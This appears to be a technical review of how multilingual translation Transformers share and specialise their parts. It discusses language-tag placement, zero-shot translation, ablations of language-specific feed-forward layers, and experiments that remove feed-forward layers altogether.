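# Finding shared and language-specific parts of multilingual translation models by layer ablation and attribution

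## What can "shared" and "language-specific" mean inside a translation model?

Multilingual machine translation uses one neural network to translate among many languages. Earlier systems used a separate network for each ordered pair of languages, such as English to Spanish, so the number of networks grew with the square of the number of languages. *Google's Multilingual Neural Machine Translation System* (Johnson, Schuster and colleagues, 2016) noted that Google supported more than 100 languages and would in theory have needed about 10,000 networks. It showed that one network could handle several pairs if each input sentence carried a marker for the desired output language. *Beyond English-Centric Multilingual Machine Translation* (Fan, Bhosale and colleagues, 2020) introduced M2M-100, which covers all 9,900 directions among 100 languages, and *No Language Left Behind* (2022) extended the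 approach to about 200 languages with NLLB-200. *Registering Source Tokens to Target Language Spaces in Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2025) acknowledges that large language models have since become the mainstream way to translate, but dedicated translation models are much smaller, which makes them easier to analyze.

A network that translates both Spanish and Korean has a fixed number of weights. Some of them must work for both languages, or training on one could not help the other. Something must also differ between the two, or the network could not produce the language the user asked for. Locating the shared and language-specific parts requires experiments, but the results depend on what "shared" means, and researchers use the word in at least four ways.

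### From source sentence to output word

Nearly all current translation models are Transformers, a design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Attention Is All You Need*. A Transformer for translation has an encoder and a decoder. If the task is to translate "Hello, how are you?" into Spanish, the encoder turns the English sentence into vectors, and the decoder produces the Spanish sentence from those vectors. Both are stacks of layers, with six layers each in the original model.

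A tokenizer splits the sentence into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Multilingual models usually have one vocabulary for all languages; NLLB-200's has 256,000 entries. The model looks up a learned vector for each token (512 numbers in the original Transformer) and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. Each later layer computes a new vector for the token, called the token's representation at that layer.

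Every encoder layer then does two things. The self-attention sub-layer mixes information between tokens. It computes a query, a key and a value vector for each token, compares each query with all the keys, and uses the resulting weights to average the values:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d_k) V

Here d_k is the number of entries in a key vector, and softmax turns the comparison scores into positive weights that add up to one. After this step, the vector for "you" can contain information about "how" and "are".

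Next comes the feed-forward layer, which transforms each token's vector separately. Qu and Watanabe (2022), in *Adapting to Non-Centered Languages for Zero-shot Multilingual Translation*, who attached small extra layers of this type to the decoder, one per language, write the ordinary layer as

FFN(h) = max(0, hW₁ + b₁)W₂ + b₂

The input h is the token's vector. In the original Transformer, the matrix W₁ expands it from 512 numbers to 2,048, the max operation sets every negative number to zero, and W₂ brings the result back to 512. The vectors b₁ and b₂ are learned offsets. Each of the 2,048 intermediate values is a neuron, which "fires" when it is above zero. The two matrices have about 2.1 million weights and the self-attention sub-layer has about 1 million, so the feed-forward layer contains two thirds of an encoder layer's weights.

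A residual connection runs around each sub-layer and adds the sub-layer's input x to its output, giving x + Sublayer(x). (A normalisation step rescales the vectors before or after.) So a feed-forward layer adds a correction to a running vector. Researchers can remove a layer in experiments because x still passes to the next layer and the model still produces some output.

The decoder produces one token at a time. Its self-attention covers only the tokens it has already produced. The next sub-layer, cross-attention, takes its queries from the decoder and its keys and values from the encoder's final vectors. The source sentence can influence the translation only through cross-attention. A feed-forward layer follows. After the last decoder layer, a linear map and a softmax give every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. If the model translates correctly, "Hola" gets the highest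 probability and is added to the decoder's input for the next step.

In *Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation*, Mutisya and Mugane (2026) give a reason not to treat cross-attention weights as a record of which source words produced which output word. When they translated from English into four African languages with the 600-million-parameter version of NLLB-200, special tokens, chiefly the end-of-sentence token, received 78 to 87 percent of the cross-attention weight. Ordinary content tokens received 9 to 17 percent. For German, Turkish, Chinese and Hindi, the content share was 17 to 20 percent. They argue that because softmax weights must sum to one, weight that isn't useful elsewhere collects on a token that is present in every sentence.

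### Language tags and where they go

To make the output Spanish, multilingual models use a language tag, an artificial token that stands for a language. Johnson and colleagues put a tag for the target language in front of the source sentence and left the network itself unchanged. They did not tag the source language, because the words almost always identify it.

Putting the target tag on the encoder input is one of the two common placements. Qu and Watanabe use it, as do Kudugunta, Caswell and colleagues (2023) in *MADLAD-400*, for Google's translation models of up to 10.7 billion parameters. The other placement puts a source tag on the encoder input and a target tag at the start of the decoder input. M2M-100 and NLLB-200 use it, as does mBART-50, the 50-language model that Tang, Tran and colleagues (2020) describe in *Multilingual Translation with Extensible Multilingual Pretraining and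 Finetuning*.

Where a model places the target-language tag determines what its encoder layers can do. In NLLB-200, the encoder receives no information about the target language. It computes the same vectors for an English sentence whether the output will be Spanish or Korean, so no part of it can specialise in a target language. In models that put the tag on the encoder input, every encoder layer can prepare for the target language. Qu, Ding and Watanabe (2024), in *Languages Transferred Within the Encoder*, found that in these models a sentence's vectors move towards the region typical of the target language as they pass up the encoder. A finding about shared encoder layers in one type of model therefore does not automatically apply to the other.

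### Translating without training data for the pair

A direction is a language pair in a given order. It is supervised if the training data contains examples of it and zero-shot if not. Johnson and colleagues trained a network on Portuguese to English and English to Spanish, then tested it on Portuguese to Spanish. It scored 21.62 BLEU, and 24.75 when the training data also included the two reverse directions. A system that translated into English and then into Spanish scored 30.91.

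BLEU scores output from 0 to 100 by how many of its short word sequences also occur in a human reference translation, with a penalty for output that is too short. A variant, spBLEU, splits all languages into tokens with one common tool, which suits languages written without spaces. chrF compares character sequences, and chrF++ adds word sequences. COMET, a trained neural metric, compares vectors computed for the source, the output and the reference.

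Most zero-shot directions exist because parallel text tends to have English on one side, so training pairs English with every other language. The benchmark EC-40 has 41 languages and 1,640 directions, of which only the 80 that involve English have training data. *Registering Source Tokens to Target Language Spaces in Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* reports that a plain encoder-decoder with 242 million parameters averaged 29.06 spBLEU in the benchmark's supervised directions and 5.86 in its zero-shot ones. A deeper model with 418 million parameters reached 30.28 and 8.64.

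Much of this gap comes from off-target output, or translation into the wrong language. In *On the Off-Target Problem of Zero-Shot Multilingual Neural Machine Translation*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2023) describe a French sentence that was tagged for German but came out in good English. Across 90 zero-shot directions, their plain model went off-target 29 percent of the time, and from Turkish to Gujarati it did so 95 percent of the time. Of the off-target outputs, 77 percent were in English, the central language, and 15 percent were copies of the input. They attribute the problem to the encoder's vectors for different target languages being jumbled together and to the decoder having produced English far more often than any other language in training.

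In the Australian example, the English sentence is an accurate translation, but its BLEU score against a German reference is close to zero. A collapse in BLEU after a layer is removed may therefore mean that the output no longer preserves the meaning of the source sentence, or only that it is in the wrong language. To distinguish the two, researchers run a language identification program over the outputs and report the off-target ratio, the share of outputs in the wrong language. These programs make mistakes, and Qu and Watanabe use theirs only to observe a general tendency.

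Zero-shot scores are also unstable across training runs. Qu and Watanabe trained their plain model five times on IWSLT17, a small four-language dataset, with different random starting weights each time. The average zero-shot BLEU had a variance of 5.28 (a standard deviation of about 2.3 points), compared with 0.021 for supervised directions.

With these measures the effect of tag placement becomes visible. Wu, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Language Tags Matter for Zero-Shot Neural Machine Translation*, trained otherwise identical models with four placements on three English-centred datasets. Supervised BLEU differed by less than 0.3 points within each dataset. Zero-shot results did not hold still at all:

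| Tag placement | IWSLT17: BLEU (off-target) | Europarl: BLEU (off-target) | TED talks: BLEU (off-target) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target on encoder | 16.00 (9%) | 32.25 (1%) | 10.69 (13%) |
| Target on decoder | 10.44 (30%) | 30.73 (1%) | 3.11 (58%) |
| Source and target on encoder | 1.98 (94%) | 8.01 (80%) | 4.07 (65%) |
| Source on encoder, target on decoder | 7.67 (49%) | 29.81 (2%) | 1.91 (77%) |

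*No Language Left Behind* instead keeps the target tag off the encoder, reporting that conditioning the encoder on the target language made zero-shot translation worse. In *Language Tokens* (2022), a third placement worked best, at least on ten European languages, with source and target tags on the encoder and a target tag on the decoder. Differences in training data may explain some of this disagreement. Wu and colleagues used 4 to 20 languages with English in every pair, while the final NLLB-200 data included thousands of directions without English. None of these experiments varies both data and placement, so the best placement remains an open question. It is safer to conclude only that models with nearly equal supervised scores can differ greatly in how they handle the target language.

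### Four senses of "shared"

The most literal sense of "shared" is sharing by construction, where the same weights serve all languages, which one can establish by reading the model's code. MADLAD-400's translation models share all their parameters across language pairs. Pires, Schmidt and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Language-Specific Layers for Multilingual Machine Translation*, gave some encoder layers separate weights for each source or target language and kept the rest common to all. The vocabulary can also be shared or separate. When Chen and colleagues gave each language its own tokens in the decoder, off-target output (text in the wrong language) fell from 29 to 5 percent, but the model became two thirds larger. When they separated the encoder's tokens as well, off-target output rose to 84 percent.

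Sharing by use depends on which parts of the model are active when it runs. Even if several languages pass through the same feed-forward layer, Spanish may activate one set of its neurons and Korean another.

Sharing by representation means that sentences with the same meaning get similar vectors whatever their language. Johnson and colleagues plotted the vectors from a model trained to translate between English and Japanese and between English and Korean, and found that translations of the same sentence clustered together. In their Portuguese-to-Spanish experiment, however, many zero-shot translations lay in a separate region from the trained directions, even though both models shared all their weights across languages. The further away a translation lay, the lower its BLEU tended to be (a correlation of −0.42). Qu and colleagues note that some later studies of Transformers have reported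 that encoders group sentences by target language, while others have reported that encoders align sentences by meaning. Their evidence supports both findings, because the alignment happens within each target language's region, so different source languages share a representation only when the target language is the same.

Finally, a part is shared by function if removing it harms translation for all languages. This definition should specify the direction of translation, since a part may matter for translating into Korean but not from it.

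A toy feed-forward layer shows how these senses come apart. Let the vector h have two numbers: x, which stands for the meaning of a word, and t, which is 1 if the target is Spanish and −1 if it is German. The layer has two neurons,

A = max(0, x + 3t − 3) and B = max(0, x − 3t − 3),

and its output is the vector (A + B, 0). For a word with x = 2:

| Target | Input h | A | B | Layer output | After the residual connection |
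|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | (2, 1) | 2 | 0 | (2, 0) | (4, 1) |
| German | (2, −1) | 0 | 2 | (2, 0) | (4, −1) |

The layer is shared by construction because there is only one set of weights. It is not shared by use, since neuron A fires only for Spanish and neuron B only for German. Whether it is shared by representation depends on where one measures. The layer's output is the same for both languages, but the vectors still differ after the residual connection adds the input back. Whether it is shared by function depends on how much one removes. Deleting the whole layer lowers the first number by 2 for both languages, while deleting only neuron A lowers it by 2 for Spanish and leaves German unchanged.

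*No Language Left Behind* reports a similar case in a full-scale model. In one set of experiments, the team replaced every other feed-forward layer with 64 parallel ones, called experts, and a learned gate that sends each token to two of them. They reserved no expert for any language. When they logged the gate's choices for 53 languages, they found that the last expert layer in the decoder sent different languages to different experts, with similar choices for related languages. Late in the encoder and early in the decoder, the choices hardly depended on the language. So the architecture shares the last decoder layer's experts among all languages, but different languages largely use different ones. A log of the gate's choices can't establish function, such as whether removing the experts that one language family favours would leave other languages unaffected. Conversely, two languages may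 have separate weights that training has pushed towards the same computation.

Ablation removes or neutralises a part of the model and measures how the output changes. Attribution leaves the model intact and divides the score of an output word among the inputs or internal parts that produced it, for instance by integrated gradients. Qu and Watanabe applied both methods to the same kind of model, one with an ordinary feed-forward layer shared by all languages and small extra ones that each serve a single target language.

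## What happens when language-specific layers are switched off in a trained model?

### One shared layer, plus a small one for each target language

Qu and Watanabe placed their small extra feed-forward layers beside the decoder's shared ones, with one for each target language except the central one. When the target is language l, the modified layer computes

FFN(h) + t_l · LSL_l(h)

FFN is the shared layer, and LSL_l, the language-specific feed-forward layer for l, has the same form but its own matrices and offsets. The number t_l sets how strongly LSL_l counts. Each language has one such number in each modified layer, which starts at 0.1 and is trained along with the other weights. Where English is the central language, it gets only FFN(h). If the user asks for German, the German layer runs, without a learned gate like the one NLLB-200's developers used for their experts. The model therefore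 receives the target language twice, from the tag in front of the source sentence and from the choice of layer in the decoder.

Qu and Watanabe built two variants. One modifies every decoder layer. The other, called SD, modifies only the middle decoder layer (of five in the experiments most relevant here) and also drops a residual connection in the middle encoder layer. Liu, Niehues and colleagues introduced the second change in *Improving Zero-Shot Translation by Disentangling Positional Information* (2020). They argued that residual connections keep the encoder's output in the word order of the source language. Each connection adds a token's own vector back in, so the third output vector stays mostly about the third source token. A layer without the connection can rearrange the sentence. On one version of the Europarl data, this change alone raised zero-shot BLEU from 8.2 to 26.7, without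 any language-specific layers. Liu and colleagues cut the connection around self-attention, whereas Qu and Watanabe describe cutting the one around the feed-forward layer and give no reason for the difference. SD therefore combines two changes, either of which might improve zero-shot translation without the other.

### Languages with a single partner

The extra layers are a remedy for the spurious correlation that Gu, Wang and colleagues (2019) described in *Improved Zero-shot Neural Machine Translation via Ignoring Spurious Correlations*. In their view, the tag should ideally control the translation's language and the source sentence its meaning. But if Spanish sentences are always paired with English translations in training, the model can learn to translate Spanish into English regardless of the tag, because the training objective doesn't penalise this. They found that zero-shot BLEU fell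 during training as the source language became a better predictor of the output language. In a Russian-to-Chinese example, English words began to appear in the output partway through training and eventually dominated it.

Qu and Watanabe hypothesise that a language paired with only one other language in the training data becomes tied to that partner, which they call "strict dependence". Earlier researchers mostly blamed English, because every other language is paired with it, but Qu and Watanabe consider that too narrow and treat English-centred data as a special case. To test their hypothesis, they built two datasets without English from the proceedings of the European Parliament.

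The first, Triangle, has three supervised directions: Italian to Dutch, Dutch to German and German to Italian, with 200,000 sentence pairs each. The three reverse directions are zero-shot. The second, Square, has French, Italian, German and Spanish, with a million sentence pairs per direction. Each language is paired in training with two of the other three, which leaves four zero-shot directions.

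The datasets differ in how much information the tag adds. In Triangle it adds none, because Italian sentences are always translated into Dutch, and the model can recognise Italian from the sentence itself. In Square an Italian sentence may have to be translated into either of two languages, and only the tag specifies which. IWSLT17, which pairs English with Italian, Romanian and Dutch, is in between, because the model needs the tag only when the source is English.

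Zero-shot results, with the off-target ratio in brackets, follow roughly this order:

| Model | IWSLT17 | Triangle | Square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain model | 16.97 (13.95%) | 1.97 (93.68%) | 31.18 (0.74%) |
| Encoder connection dropped, no language-specific layers | 20.37 (1.80%) | 16.60 (4.95%) | 30.30 (0.77%) |
| SD | 21.35 (2.03%) | 19.07 (0.92%) | 31.26 (0.75%) |
| Language-specific layers in every decoder layer | 21.15 (2.05%) | 20.56 (0.13%) | 31.49 (0.74%) |

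On Triangle, the plain model failed at zero-shot translation in all five training runs, although it scored 25.75 BLEU in the supervised directions. On Square, it did almost as well zero-shot as supervised (32.04).

Square also has five times as much data per direction as Triangle, its models trained for five times as many steps, and three of its four languages are Romance. An experiment on IWSLT17 controls for the amount of data. Qu and Watanabe added 30,000 sentence pairs for each of three directions (Italian to Romanian, Romanian to Dutch, Dutch to Italian) and tested the plain model on the reverse directions, which stayed zero-shot. Italian to Dutch rose from 18.69 to 23.27 BLEU, Romanian to Italian from 16.43 to 22.17, and Dutch to Romanian from 14.13 to 21.61. Most of the gain remained when they cut the original data from 145,000 to 90,000 sentences per direction, which left the model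 with less data in total than it had before the additions.

An independent experiment supports this. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Zero-shot Neural Machine Translation*, trained a model only on German to English and English to French. It scored 6.0 BLEU on German to French, compared with 31.7 for translating through English. When they added the task of restoring English sentences with 30 percent of the tokens masked, the German to French score rose to 31.1, although the task involved no new language pair. With this task, an English input could require either English or French output, so the model had to use the tag to choose the output language.

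Zero-shot translation can still work when each language has only one training partner. Gu and colleagues trained a plain model on just two language pairs, Spanish–English and French–German, in both directions. The tag was as redundant there as in Triangle, yet zero-shot scores ranged from 14.3 BLEU (English to German) to 29.5 (French to Spanish). They used 1.8 million examples per pair and put the tag at the start of the decoder input, and either difference might explain the better result. In data like these, the source language and the tag both predict the output language perfectly, so the training data can't determine which one a model relies on. That must depend on the architecture, the tag placement and perhaps luck.

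### Removing the extra layer

Qu and Watanabe took an SD model trained on Triangle, switched off its language-specific layers so that the middle decoder layer computed only FFN(h), and translated the test set again without retraining. They then scored the translations that should have been in the zero-shot language against references in the supervised language.

| Source | Supervised BLEU, before → after | Zero-shot BLEU, before → after | Zero-shot output after removal, rescored |
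|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | to Dutch: 26.80 → 25.19 | to German: 18.44 → 0.64 | as Dutch: 24.85 |
| Dutch | to German: 26.28 → 25.77 | to Italian: 19.80 → 0.75 | as German: 24.46 |
| German | to Italian: 26.00 → 25.56 | to Dutch: 16.36 → 1.02 | as Italian: 25.49 |

From the first two columns of scores, one might conclude that the small layers contain whatever the model knows about translating unseen pairs. The last column rules that out. The failed German translations of Italian sentences were reasonable Dutch translations of them, nearly as good as when the model had the Dutch tag. (The table's caption could be taken to mean that the reference was the model's own Dutch output. The main text says that it was the Italian-to-Dutch test set, and the closeness of the scores fits that reading.)

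In one example, the input was the Italian sentence "la quarta priorità concerne l'attenzione che occorre prestare ai nuovi rischi", with the German tag in front, and the reference was "die vierte priorität gilt den neuen risiken". The ablated model produced a complete Dutch translation, "de vierde prioriteit is de aandacht die moet worden besteed aan nieuwe risico's" ("the fourth priority is the attention that must be paid to new risks"). It keeps the phrase about paying attention, which the German reference leaves out. The only word it shares with that reference is "die", which means "that" in the Dutch sentence and "the" in the German one.

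In another example from the appendix to Qu and Watanabe's paper, a Dutch sentence with the Italian tag came out in German, again the language that training had paired with the source. The Dutch mentions problems that may arise in future, for instance with internal migration, but the German omits both the problems and the word "internal". In the supervised directions, two short translations still matched their references word for word. A long one about airport charges was still in Dutch, but it described the speaker as "forced" into deregulation, where the Italian describes him as stuffed with it. The appendix doesn't print the intact model's translations of these sentences, so the errors may be unrelated to the ablation.

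Rescoring needs a test set in which every sentence exists in all the languages, but it takes little extra work and shows whether output in the wrong language still has the right meaning. Yang, Lee and Tadepalli (2024), in *Language-Informed Beam Search Decoding for Multilingual Machine Translation*, applied it to an ordinary multilingual model that sometimes produced English when it should have translated French into German. The 172 English outputs scored 26.92 BLEU against English references. When they told the same model to translate the same French sentences into English, its output scored 34.91. The off-target output was therefore 7.99 points worse than the deliberate translation, compared with a difference of between 0.07 and 1.31 points in the ablated SD model.

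With the language-specific layers off, a request for German differs from a request for Dutch only in the tag in front of the Italian sentence. Both requests produce Dutch of almost equal quality, so the rest of the network must have learned to make very little use of the tag. The ablated model behaves much like the plain model on Triangle, which went off-target 93.68 percent of the time.

A model can learn to translate outside the supervised direction without language-specific layers. The comparison model with only the encoder change has none, and it reached 16.60 BLEU on Triangle with under 5 percent of its output off-target. Removing the layers at test time therefore has a different effect from training without them. When the small layers are present during training, they can determine the output language, so the shared layers need not learn to do so. The shared layers can learn to follow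 the tag if the model is trained without the small layers and something loosens the link to the source language. The comparison is slightly uncertain because the two models may not drop the same residual connection, but the gap between about 1 and 16.60 BLEU is large enough to allow for that difference.

### Removing the tag instead

Qu and Watanabe also ran the opposite test on IWSLT17, keeping the language-specific layers and taking away the tag. When they trained models without any tags, the results were as follows:

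| Model | With tags: supervised / zero-shot BLEU | Without tags: supervised / zero-shot BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder change only | 32.57 / 20.74 | 23.72 / 0.56 |
| SD | 32.48 / 21.16 | 32.62 / 19.46 |
| Language-specific layers in every decoder layer | 32.95 / 21.00 | 32.88 / 20.85 |

The first model had to fail, since without a tag nothing in it indicates which language to produce. The other two can still work because they get that information from the choice of layer, but they need surprisingly little of it. In SD without tags, the encoder gets no information about the target language (as in NLLB-200), and for the first output word, neither do the decoder layers below the middle one. The target language enters at a single point, through one small term, yet only 2.1 percent of the zero-shot output is off-target. The encoder's output must therefore work for translation into both Romanian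 and Dutch. The content up to that point is shared by construction, and it is good enough to translate from. The ablation on Triangle doesn't guarantee this, because there the tag could influence every encoder layer.

Removing tags only at test time, from models that had trained with them, did limited damage. Over the six zero-shot directions, the model with language-specific layers throughout the decoder lost between 0.08 and 0.87 BLEU, and SD lost between 1.40 and 2.59. Qu and Watanabe suggest that tags may even interfere with the encoding of ordinary words, because the Romanian tag received most of the self-attention weight in a sentence they plotted. One sentence is weak evidence, and special tokens often collect attention weight for reasons unrelated to meaning. Switching off the language-specific layers on IWSLT17 as well would have been more useful. Training on that dataset gives the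 shared layers some encouragement to learn the tag, at least for English sources, so the output might not revert to the supervised direction as completely as it did on Triangle.

They did vary the number of language-specific layers on IWSLT17, but by retraining. They started with language-specific layers throughout the decoder and removed them from the top and bottom until only the middle one remained. Supervised scores stayed about the same. Zero-shot BLEU fell as they removed layers from models with an ordinary encoder, but it hardly changed when they had also removed the encoder's residual connection. So the two changes in SD can partly replace each other, and we can't attribute its zero-shot scores to the language-specific layer alone.

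A language-specific layer can also be added to a trained model. German was added to the IWSLT17 models using 15,000 English–German sentence pairs per direction, with the German layer in SD initialized to the average of the existing language-specific layers. SD then averaged 16.55 BLEU on zero-shot translation into German, against 14.31 for the plain model. The shared weights were also trained further, so the new layer may not account for the whole result.

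The learned weights t are harder to interpret than they look. On OPUS-100, which pairs English with 99 other languages, Qu and Watanabe averaged each language's weights over the decoder layers. Among languages with equal amounts of training data, those from the same family had relatively similar weights. It is tempting to take t as a measure of how far a language depends on its own layer. But t multiplies a layer that has its own output matrix W₂ and offset b₂, and doubling both of these while halving t changes nothing:

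(t/2) · [max(0, hW₁ + b₁) · 2W₂ + 2b₂] = t · [max(0, hW₁ + b₁)W₂ + b₂]

Two languages can therefore have different values of t and still depend equally on their layers. A better measure would be the size of the whole term t · LSL(h) relative to FFN(h), which the paper doesn't report.

### Does the shared feed-forward layer hold the meaning?

From the ablation, Qu and Watanabe conclude that the shared feed-forward layer has built "a consistent semantic representation" and that training has coupled it to the supervised directions. The first part of this claim goes beyond the experiment. They never removed the shared feed-forward layer. The encoder and all of the attention also stayed in place. By count, the ablated model still had 25 sub-layers, two in each of five encoder layers and three in each of five decoder layers. The experiment shows that these 25 together can translate Italian into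 Dutch. It gives no reason to single out the one that happens to sit beside the missing term. (Their separate attribution analysis does favour the shared feed-forward layers.)

A more modest account explains the ablation equally well. Suppose that the rest of the network scores words by how well they fit the meaning, with a preference for the supervised language, and that each language-specific layer merely adds a bonus to words of its own language. For the first word of the Italian sentence above, Dutch "de" and German "die" are both correct. With invented scores:

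| Condition | Dutch "de" | German "die" | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch requested, layers on | 4 + 5 = 9 | 1 | Dutch |
| German requested, layers on | 4 | 1 + 5 = 6 | German |
| Either requested, layers off | 4 | 1 | Dutch |

Without the bonus, a request for German produces Dutch, while a request for Dutch produces the same word as before. The ablation has the same pattern, which arises no matter where in the network the 4 and the 1 come from. On this account, the language-specific layer selects the language, and the content it acts on could be anywhere else in the network.

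The selector might not have to work on every word. Yang and colleagues followed the search for a translation step by step and found that their model gave a low probability to the first word in a wrong language but high probabilities to the words after it, so a sentence that begins in English tends to continue in English. Keeping more candidates during the search makes such sentences more likely to be chosen, and in German to French the off-target ratio rose from 23.1 to 41.4 percent when they kept 20 candidates instead of 5. If SD works similarly, running the German layer for the first word or two might be enough to get a German sentence. Qu and Watanabe's code would allow this test, but they don't report one.

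The language-specific layers probably do more than select the output language. On Triangle, removing them lowered scores in the supervised directions by up to 1.61 points, although the output was still in the right language in the examples Qu and Watanabe print. On OPUS-100, using language-specific layers throughout the decoder raised supervised translation out of English from 19.50 to 26.17 BLEU. Some of that gain may come from fewer outputs in the wrong language, which can't be checked because the paper reports no off-target ratio for supervised directions. But with 99 languages sharing the same weights, the extra layers probably also store knowledge about their languages. Translation into English also improved, from 27.60 to 29.33, even though English has no layer of its own, possibly because the shared layers had less to do. The extra layers don't reliably control the output language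 at that scale. With the requested language's layer running throughout the decoder, 34.46 percent of the zero-shot output was still off-target, compared with 63.96 percent for the plain model.

Studies of other models also suggest that choosing the output language is a large part of the zero-shot problem, but not all of it. Wu, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *How Far can 100 Samples Go?*, fine-tuned an English-centred model of eight languages on one sentence in all eight. The off-target ratio fell from 51.8 to 1.9 percent, and zero-shot chrF rose from 25.7 to 36.2. One sentence can't teach a model to translate between Finnish and Italian, so most of the ability must have been there already. But scores also rose clearly on sentences that had already come out in the correct language before fine-tuning. *Towards a Better Understanding of Variations in Zero-Shot Neural Machine Translation Performance*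 (2023) reports scores from 0.1 to 34.6 spBLEU among directions with less than 5 percent off-target output, so a model can evidently choose the right language and still translate badly.

The second part of Qu and Watanabe's claim, that the model has become tied to its supervised directions, has much better support, since the ablated model reverted to them in all three cases. It is less clear which part of the model is responsible. Qu and colleagues later found that in English-centred models with the tag on the encoder input, the encoder's final vectors for zero-shot pairs cluster around those for translation into English instead of separating cleanly by target language. Something similar may happen on Triangle, in which case the representation of an Italian sentence with the German tag would already favour Dutch before it reaches the decoder.

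Qu and Watanabe removed only the language-specific layers, which isn't enough to show that the meaning is in the shared feed-forward layer. That would also require removing the shared layer while leaving the German one on, and checking whether the output stays German but loses its content. *Translation Heads* (2026) runs both halves of this kind of test on attention heads in language models.

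## How much do translation models depend on their feed-forward layers?

Qu and Watanabe attributed the meaning of the sentence to the shared feed-forward layer but never removed that layer. Other researchers have removed such layers, mostly from models that translate a single language pair. Their results depend heavily on whether the rest of the model could adapt to the removal during training.

### Feed-forward layers as memories

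The idea that these layers store content owes much to Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. Each neuron of a feed-forward layer has one column of the matrix W₁, which they call its key kᵢ, and one row of W₂, its value vᵢ. With these, the layer's formula becomes

FFN(h) = Σᵢ max(0, h·kᵢ + b₁ᵢ) vᵢ + b₂

The better a token's vector h matches a key, the more of that key's value the layer adds to the running vector. Attention computes its keys and values from each sentence, but a feed-forward layer's keys and values are fixed weights, so they can store information learned in training.

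Geva and colleagues sampled ten keys from each layer of a 16-layer English language model and asked graduate students to look for patterns in the 25 pieces of text that activated each key most. The students found at least one pattern for every key, often a shared final word, such as "substitutes", in the lower layers and more often a topic, such as television series, in the higher ones. To interpret a value, Geva and colleagues multiplied it by the matrix that scores output words. They then checked whether the top-scoring word came next in the text that most activated that value's key. It almost never did in the first ten layers, but the rate then rose to 3.5 percent, compared with 0.0004 percent by chance.

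That is far above chance, but it leaves most values unexplained. Hundreds of neurons are also active at once, and in at least 68 percent of cases, the word ranked highest by a layer's total output was not ranked highest by any single value. The memory view is still in use, and *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives "a knowledge retrieval module" as one interpretation of the layer.

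None of this evidence comes from a translation model. If a translation decoder works the same way, the values in its upper layers promote particular output words, and a value that promotes the German "Hund" doesn't help the model write Spanish. Those layers would then probably hold a lot of language-specific knowledge, even though all languages use the same weights. So the memory view is a reason to look for content in feed-forward layers, but not to expect that all languages share it.

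### Training without them

A direct test is to build a model without these layers from the start. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *On the Sub-layer Functionalities of Transformer Decoder*, left the feed-forward part out of all six decoder layers, which removed half the weights in those decoder layers. English to German fell from 27.45 to 27.29 BLEU and English to French from 40.39 to 40.07, while English to Chinese rose from 32.24 to 33.15. In a larger model, all three scores fell by 0.13 to 0.46 points. Human raters who compared 100 Chinese translations saw practically no difference in fluency or adequacy.

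The idea came from a probe, a small extra decoder trained to reconstruct the source or target sentence from the vectors at different points in the translation decoder. The probe reconstructed them about as well from the vectors just before the feed-forward layer as from those just after.

Pires, Lopes and colleagues (2023) extended the experiment to the encoder in *One Wide Feedforward is All You Need*, using 296 million English-German sentence pairs. They also tried using the same feed-forward weights in every encoder layer. They call this "sharing", but it is also called "tying", which avoids confusion with sharing weights across languages.

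| Encoder feed-forward layers | Decoder feed-forward layers | BLEU | Parameters (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six separate | Six separate | 35.6 | 228 |
| Six separate | None | 35.2 | 178 |
| None | Six separate | 34.7 | 178 |
| None | None | 33.5 | 127 |
| One, tied | None | 35.3 | 136 |
| One, tied, 12 times as wide | None | 36.5 | 228 |

Even the model with no feed-forward layers, which translates with little more than attention and word vectors, loses only 2.1 points. Leaving them out of only the decoder lowers the score by 0.4 points, and leaving them out of only the encoder lowers it by 0.9. These losses add up to 1.3 points, less than the 2.1 lost when both are left out, so the layers on each side probably compensate to some extent for missing layers on the other.

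A decoder that produces only German might need less storage than one that produces many languages, so Pires and colleagues also trained models on ten languages, using the data from the earlier study of language-specific encoder layers. The full model averaged 26.8 spBLEU. A model with one tied feed-forward layer in the encoder and none in the decoder averaged 25.5, a loss of 1.3 points compared with 0.3 for English to German. Multilingual models may therefore depend more on these layers, but the experiment changed the encoder and decoder together, so it can't separate their effects. When Pires and colleagues widened the tied layer until the model was as large as the original, the average rose to 28.0, with significant gains in 79 of the 90 directions. A decoder without feed-forward layers can therefore produce ten languages, including Japanese, Korean and Swahili, at least when the encoder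 has a very wide feed-forward layer.

Do the remaining parts arrive at the same representations by another route? To find out, Pires and colleagues ran the same English sentences and German references through different models and compared the resulting vectors. Their first measure is called linear centered kernel alignment, or CKA. Let A and B be tables of vectors from two models, with one row per sentence and each column shifted to have a mean of zero. Then

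CKA(A, B) = ‖AᵀB‖² / (‖AᵀA‖ · ‖BᵀB‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. (The paper prints ABᵀ in the numerator, which must be a slip, because the result would then change if one model's vectors were merely rotated.) The score is 1 if the two tables differ only by a rotation and a change of scale. For the second measure, they took the 100 or so nearest neighbours of each sentence in each model and divided the number of neighbours that the two lists have in common by the number that appear in either.

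The baseline is the similarity between two ordinary models that differ only in their random starting weights, since even these don't agree perfectly. The decoder trained without feed-forward layers reached 96 percent of the baseline CKA and 87 percent of the baseline neighbour score, while the encoder trained without them reached 90 and 71 percent. The raw neighbour scores imply that two ordinary models share roughly 76 of 100 neighbours, compared with 70 for the decoder without feed-forward layers and an ordinary one, and 60 for the encoder. The decoder's attention layers evidently learned to arrange sentences in much the same way without feed-forward layers. The comparison covers only English to German, so it can't show whether a multilingual decoder would also keep its languages arranged in the same way.

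Pires and colleagues conclude that attention is less redundant than the feed-forward layers, because scores dropped from 35.6 to as low as 25.7 when they tied the attention weights across layers. But every large drop occurred in a model with tied self-attention in the decoder. Tying only the encoder's self-attention, or only the cross-attention, gave 35.5. The large drops may come from a failure of training, since a tied layer could in principle learn to output zeros, which is the same as having no self-attention. Yang and colleagues trained decoders without self-attention and lost 4.7 BLEU on English to German. Pires and colleagues lost 9.1 by tying it, though they used different data and a larger model.

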